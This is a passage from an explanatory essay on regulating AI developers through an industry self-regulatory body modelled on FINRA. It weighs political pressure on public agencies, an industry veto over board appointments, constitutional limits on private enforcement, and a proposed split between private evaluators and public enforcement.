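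Public oversight is vulnerable to political pressure. Gadinis points out that since a Supreme Court decision in June 2026, the president can dismiss the head of almost any federal agency at will. A supervisor could then relax a grade for a political ally or block a critic's model. Thomas would protect the body by letting only its own board remove board members. But new independent members would need the approval of most of the industry's members, which gives developers a veto over the people meant to restrain them. Letting the industry comment on candidates but not block them would be safer.

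The Constitution limits how much power Congress can give a private body. In November 2024 a federal appeals court found that FINRA had probably broken those limits when it tried to expel the firm Alpine Securities through a fast procedure with no chance of SEC review, according to Bloomberg Law's *Finra Faces Constitutional Challenges After Appeal Ducks Issues* (2025). An AI body that could keep a model off the market would face the same objection. Frazier argues that government review makes such a body more lawful but also brings back the delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid.

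Frazier proposes dividing the work by how coercive it is. Private evaluators could design tests, run them and publish grades, while a public agency would have to make or promptly review any decision to punish a developer or stop a release. Congress could set deadlines for the agency and decide whether a model may be used during an appeal, with temporary safeguards. This division would also fit the evidence on leniency, since evaluators would not have to punish the companies whose cooperation they need. But it would require Congress to pass a law, and the three companies could launch their authority first.
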